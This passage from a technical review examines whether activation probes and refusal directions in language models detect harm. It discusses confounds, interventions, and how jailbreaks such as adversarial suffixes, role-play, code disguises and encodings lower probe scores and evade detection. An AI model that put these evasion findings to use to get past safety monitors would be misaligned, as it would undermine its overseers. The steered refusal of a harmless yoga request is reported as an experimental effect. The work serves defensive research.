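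This result should not count as evidence. In November 2026, Mitra added a notice that errors in the evaluation code mean the paper's empirical results are not supported. The selection of cases was also a problem because the probe had missed all ten attacks, so any change to its decisions could only increase the number it flagged.

A better control would include both attacks the probe catches and attacks it misses, and replace the harmful request in each with a harmless one of the same length. Suppose a probe flags 90 of 100 attacks, and still flags 85 of those 90 after the replacement. The attack wording would then be enough to explain nearly all of its detections. If it flagged only 5 of the 90, the harmful request would matter for most of the detections.

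The same control also suits attacks on agents that read a screen. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* describes a probe with an AUROC of 0.998 for malicious instructions overlaid on a web page. The labels recorded only whether the page had an overlay, so the probe could succeed without detecting anything malicious. Putting harmless text in the same overlay would test whether the probe responds to the malicious content or just the overlay.

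### Results by dataset, model and layer

Llama-3.1-8B appears in several of these studies, and the results for it differ greatly:

| Study | Training data | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | BeaverTails and Alpaca | AdvBench | 41.7% caught |
| Doda | Another collection of plain prompts | AdvBench | At least 99.2% caught |
| Tsatsos | XSTest | New groups from XSTest | AUROC 0.908 (text 0.728) |
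| Tsatsos | XSTest | OR-Bench | AUROC 0.669 (text 0.640) |

Tsatsos used the base model and the others used the instruction-tuned version, but this probably matters little. Wang and colleagues tested both, and their probes caught 46.7% of AdvBench on the base model and 41.7% on the instruction-tuned one.

The choice of datasets is a more likely explanation. On XSTest, Llama's activations clearly helped separate safe from unsafe prompts beyond what the text classifiers achieved, but the evidence for such an advantage on OR-Bench is weak. Training probes on pairs of prompts with the same vocabulary but different intent may help them rely less on keywords. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that this training made probes substantially more robust on such pairs, though only in a preliminary pilot.

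The advantage over text also depends on the model. Of the four models, Qwen2.5-32B had the largest advantage, about 0.20 on both XSTest and OR-Bench. One model is not enough to show that larger models represent harm better, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the probes on 70- and 72-billion-parameter models collapsed too.

The evidence about layers is weaker still. On three models, Wang and colleagues compared the first layer after the embeddings with a middle layer and the last one:

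| Layer | Accuracy on familiar data | AdvBench caught |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.2–97.9% | 23.3–32.5% |
| Middle | 99.6–99.9% | 31.7–46.0% |
| Last | 99.5–99.6% | 34.2–43.4% |

On familiar data, probes perform almost equally well at every layer, with over 94% accuracy even at the first. Probes at later layers caught 8 to 18 percentage points more of the AdvBench prompts. Further computation may make harm easier to detect, but each layer has its own probe and threshold, so the difference could also come from where the thresholds fell. Tsatsos chose layers by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, but the best layer for Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 27 to 45 depending on which group of prompts he held out. These results don't support the claim that a model represents harm at one particular layer.

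## Test whether the model uses the signal

A high probe score doesn't show that the model uses the signal. Researchers fit the probe after the model has been trained, so the fit doesn't depend on what later layers do with the activation. Testing whether the model uses the signal requires an intervention.

### Decodable but unused

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on one of these models still told past from present with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training data had mixed tenses. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. With randomly initialized vectors, accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was again nearly the same whether or not tense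 varied in training.

In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues had a network judge whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at random into half the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe detected it well above chance.

Language models learn to predict text, which requires tracking subject, tone and much else. A harm probe may therefore read information that helps the model continue the text but has no effect on whether the model refuses.

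In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, uses the grammatical information that probes find in its activations. They removed the directions that let linear probes predict a grammatical property, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. BERT was right 94% of the time before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (best constant guess) | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy afterwards | After removing as many random directions |
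|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Type of named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 92% (32%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probe for phrase starts did much better than guessing, but removing the information the probe relied on didn't make BERT any worse at predicting words. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much the property mattered for word prediction.

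The result for phrase starts is specific to a task in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with about 0.3 for removing random directions.

Other interventions suggest that models do use what probes find. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on tests of subject-verb agreement. A high probe score alone does not show whether a model uses the signal.

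### Removing and adding a direction

The removal test deletes the activation's component along the probe's direction, which some researchers also do to correct for confounds. If the model depends on that component, its behaviour should change. The addition test adds a multiple of that direction to the activation. If behaviour changes, later layers respond to the addition, but they may not rely on the direction in normal use.

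Shifting activations far enough along a probe's direction can change a model's behavior even if that direction is nearly orthogonal to the one the model uses. Suppose a model refuses when the activation's component along some direction v exceeds 5, and the probe's direction has a cosine of 0.1 with v. Shifting a harmless prompt's activation 60 units along the probe's direction raises the component along v by 6, which could be enough to cause a refusal. But if the harmful and harmless means are only 8 units apart, a shift of 8 units raises it by just 0.8. Researchers should therefore report the effect of a shift no larger than the distance between the class means.

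Random directions are a basic control. With 4,096 coordinates, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, with v, so a 60-unit push along it changes the component along v by only about 0.9. The probe's direction would easily produce a larger change, even if its link to v came from a confound such as tone. A harder test is an equal push along a direction for an unrelated property, such as whether the prompt is a question. Such directions are also better controls for removal, because prompts usually vary little along a random direction, so deleting it barely changes the activation.

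The test also needs harmless prompts. If pushing activations along the direction makes the model refuse nearly every prompt, the direction affects refusal, but the model may still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

An intervention can also change behaviour by damaging the model. Researchers often count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a model that produces gibberish would seem to have stopped refusing. Researchers need to check that the model's answers still make sense and that it still performs well on unrelated tasks. In the last row of the table, removing any 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions would cause most of the loss.

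Elazar and colleagues also gave the deleted property back to BERT as a label and retrained the final step. Accuracy recovered fully when the property was part of speech, but only to 73.8% when it was grammatical relations, because removing those had deleted other information too.

### The refusal direction

The best-known direction in this field was chosen using such tests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed several difference-of-means directions from harmful and harmless instructions. They chose among them by their effect on refusals rather than by how well they separated the prompts, and favoured those that changed other behaviour least. On separate prompts across 13 models, removing the chosen direction reduced refusals and adding it caused them.

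Scores on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed for most models, which is evidence against general damage. But accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Some TruthfulQA questions are about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

Arditi and colleagues caution that the direction could represent harm or danger instead of refusal. When they added the direction to one model's activations, the model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Adding the direction may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, or it may have made the model refuse and then supply a reason.

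Arditi and colleagues studied a suffix that got one small model to comply with harmful requests. The suffix lowered the requests' scores on the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length did not. A detector built on this direction would miss the attack, although the requests are as harmful as before. Arditi and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Zou and colleagues, in which such suffixes hardly changed a representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be right if the model has separate signals for harmfulness and refusal.

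### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues argue for two signals in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). Chat software adds fixed tokens after the user's message, so they compared activations at the message's last token with those at the end of the whole input. Their prompts included harmful ones the model accepted and harmless ones it refused. At the end of the message, the activations for these prompts resembled those for other prompts with the same harmfulness, but at the end of the input, they resembled those for other prompts that got the same response, acceptance or refusal. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

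The model might simply have misjudged the prompts it handled wrongly, in which case the second grouping could still reflect harmfulness as the model saw it. To test this, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. They give these examples:

| Request | No intervention | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
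|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the answer in the way we would expect if the model's judgement of harm had changed. It also makes models refuse harmless requests when there is no appended question, so its effect isn't just to make the word "Certainly" more likely.

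The evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement unchanged is weaker. For the cake, "No" is both the correct answer and a common way to refuse, so pushing the model towards refusal words would produce "No" whatever it judged. A reader on the forum LessWrong asked what happens without the two set answers. According to the reply under *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the results are mixed, and the model sometimes declines to answer. Using "A" and "B" as the answers, and swapping their meanings in half the trials, would separate the model's judgement from its choice of words.

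A refusal detector can easily be mistaken for a harm detector. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful test prompts and 3 of 100 harmless ones. A detector that registers only whether the model will refuse has an AUROC of 0.5 + (0.95 − 0.03)/2 = 0.96 on these prompts. On just the five harmful prompts the model accepted and the three harmless ones it refused, its AUROC is 0. Researchers should report AUROC separately for prompts the model accepts and prompts it refuses.

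*HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families, but only at some depths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly at right angles at layer 27. At layer 27, successful role-play attacks scored high on harmfulness and low on refusal. Successful reworded requests scored low on harmfulness and high on refusal, so a high refusal score doesn't guarantee a refusal. Requests disguised as code scored low on both. Either direction alone would therefore miss two of the three kinds of attack.

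These directions may also reflect differences between datasets, because Chua and colleagues took harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless ones from UltraChat. They report that harmfulness scores recover once the model starts writing a harmful response, and conclude that the model recognises what it is writing. But they built the direction for responses by comparing harmful responses with benign ones, so this direction may detect the responses' subject or wording rather than their harmfulness.

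Chua and colleagues then trained models to activate both directions together on harmful prompts. This cut the average attack success rate more than fourfold on two models. The training also included examples of refusals, so the link between the directions may not explain all of the reduction.

### What a change in behaviour leaves open

A direction can pass both tests and still mix harm with format. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for harm and one for the attack template, and the model refuses when the harm coordinate exceeds 3. The imaginary team compares harmful requests in templates, at (6, 8), with plain harmless ones, at (0, 0), and gets the direction (0.6, 0.8).

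| Prompt | Harm, template | Detector's score | Harm coordinate after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in a template | 6, 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Harmful, plain | 6, 0 | 3.6 | 3.84 |
| Harmless, in a template | 0, 8 | 6.4 | −3.84 |
| Harmless, plain | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both tests succeed on the team's own prompts. Removing the direction stops the refusals in the first row, and adding 10 units of it makes the model refuse the prompts in the last row. But the detector scores a harmless request in a template above a plain harmful request, which the model still refuses after the team removes the direction. The team would have to run the interventions on all four groups to discover this.

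A causal effect also doesn't show that the signal is common to all attacks. Kirch and colleagues used probes to change how often models complied, even though those probes often failed on unfamiliar attacks.

### When removal changes nothing

If removing a direction has no effect, the model may not use that direction, or it may have another copy of the information. Other tokens still contain the request, and later layers can compute the signal again from them. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Their method removes only what a linear probe can find, so later layers may also recover the property from what remains.

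After removing the signal, researchers can train new probes on the later layers to check whether it is gone. If those probes still detect harm, researchers can't conclude much from unchanged behaviour about whether the model uses the signal. If the probes fail and the model still refuses the same prompts, the signal they measure is probably not needed for those refusals.

### Lost or unread?

This problem arises in the encoding experiments of Zhang and colleagues, in which models largely stopped distinguishing harmful from harmless requests when deciding what to refuse. The encoding may destroy the model's representation of harm, or it may leave the representation intact but stop it from affecting refusal. More or better safety data may fix the first case, but in the second, developers need to repair the link between recognising harm and refusing.

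Uneven comprehension is an unlikely explanation, because in 15 of 16 combinations of model and encoding, the models decoded harmful and harmless requests at rates within 0.02 of each other. Zhang and colleagues withdrew their probe result. Their remaining evidence is that a direction derived from plain prompts worked less well on new encoded ones. This is weak evidence that the encoding degraded the representation, since it might only have moved the signal to another direction. They say that settling the question would take more prompts and an intervention.

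A suitable experiment would use many matched pairs of requests in plain, template-only and encoded form, keeping all versions of a pair on the same side of the train-test split. It would train one probe on plain prompts and another on encoded prompts, so that the second could find the signal even if encoding changed where it appears in the activations. The second probe would have to beat a text-only baseline on the encoded prompts, because swapping letters for fixed lookalikes preserves how often each word appears, and a probe could therefore succeed on vocabulary alone.

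For the intervention, they would compute the harmful-minus-harmless difference from plain training prompts and again from encoded ones. They would add each difference, scaled to the same length, to held-out harmless encoded prompts and measure how much refusals rise. Adding the plain difference to plain harmless prompts would show how large an effect to expect. The possible results are:

| Probe trained on encoded prompts | Adding the plain difference | Adding the encoded difference | Likely explanation |
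|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the baseline | Raises refusals | Little effect | Unread: harm is present in a form that doesn't affect refusal |
| Beats the baseline | Little effect | Little effect | Unread: refusal no longer responds to harm |
| Beats the baseline | Raises refusals | Raises refusals | Neither: something else, such as the template, may be causing refusals |
| Doesn't beat it | Raises refusals | Little effect | Lost |
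| Doesn't beat it | Little effect | Little effect | Undecided: both may have failed |

Three of the four models refused 30% to 63% of harmless encoded requests, so their refusal rates could still rise. Llama refused 99%, so detecting an increase would require a graded measure, such as the probability of starting a reply with a refusal.

The experiment compares the rise in refusals on encoded prompts with the rise on plain ones, so it uses four refusal rates. If these rates were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two rises could be as large as 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts per condition. That is 0.10 with 100 prompts and 0.03 with 1,000.
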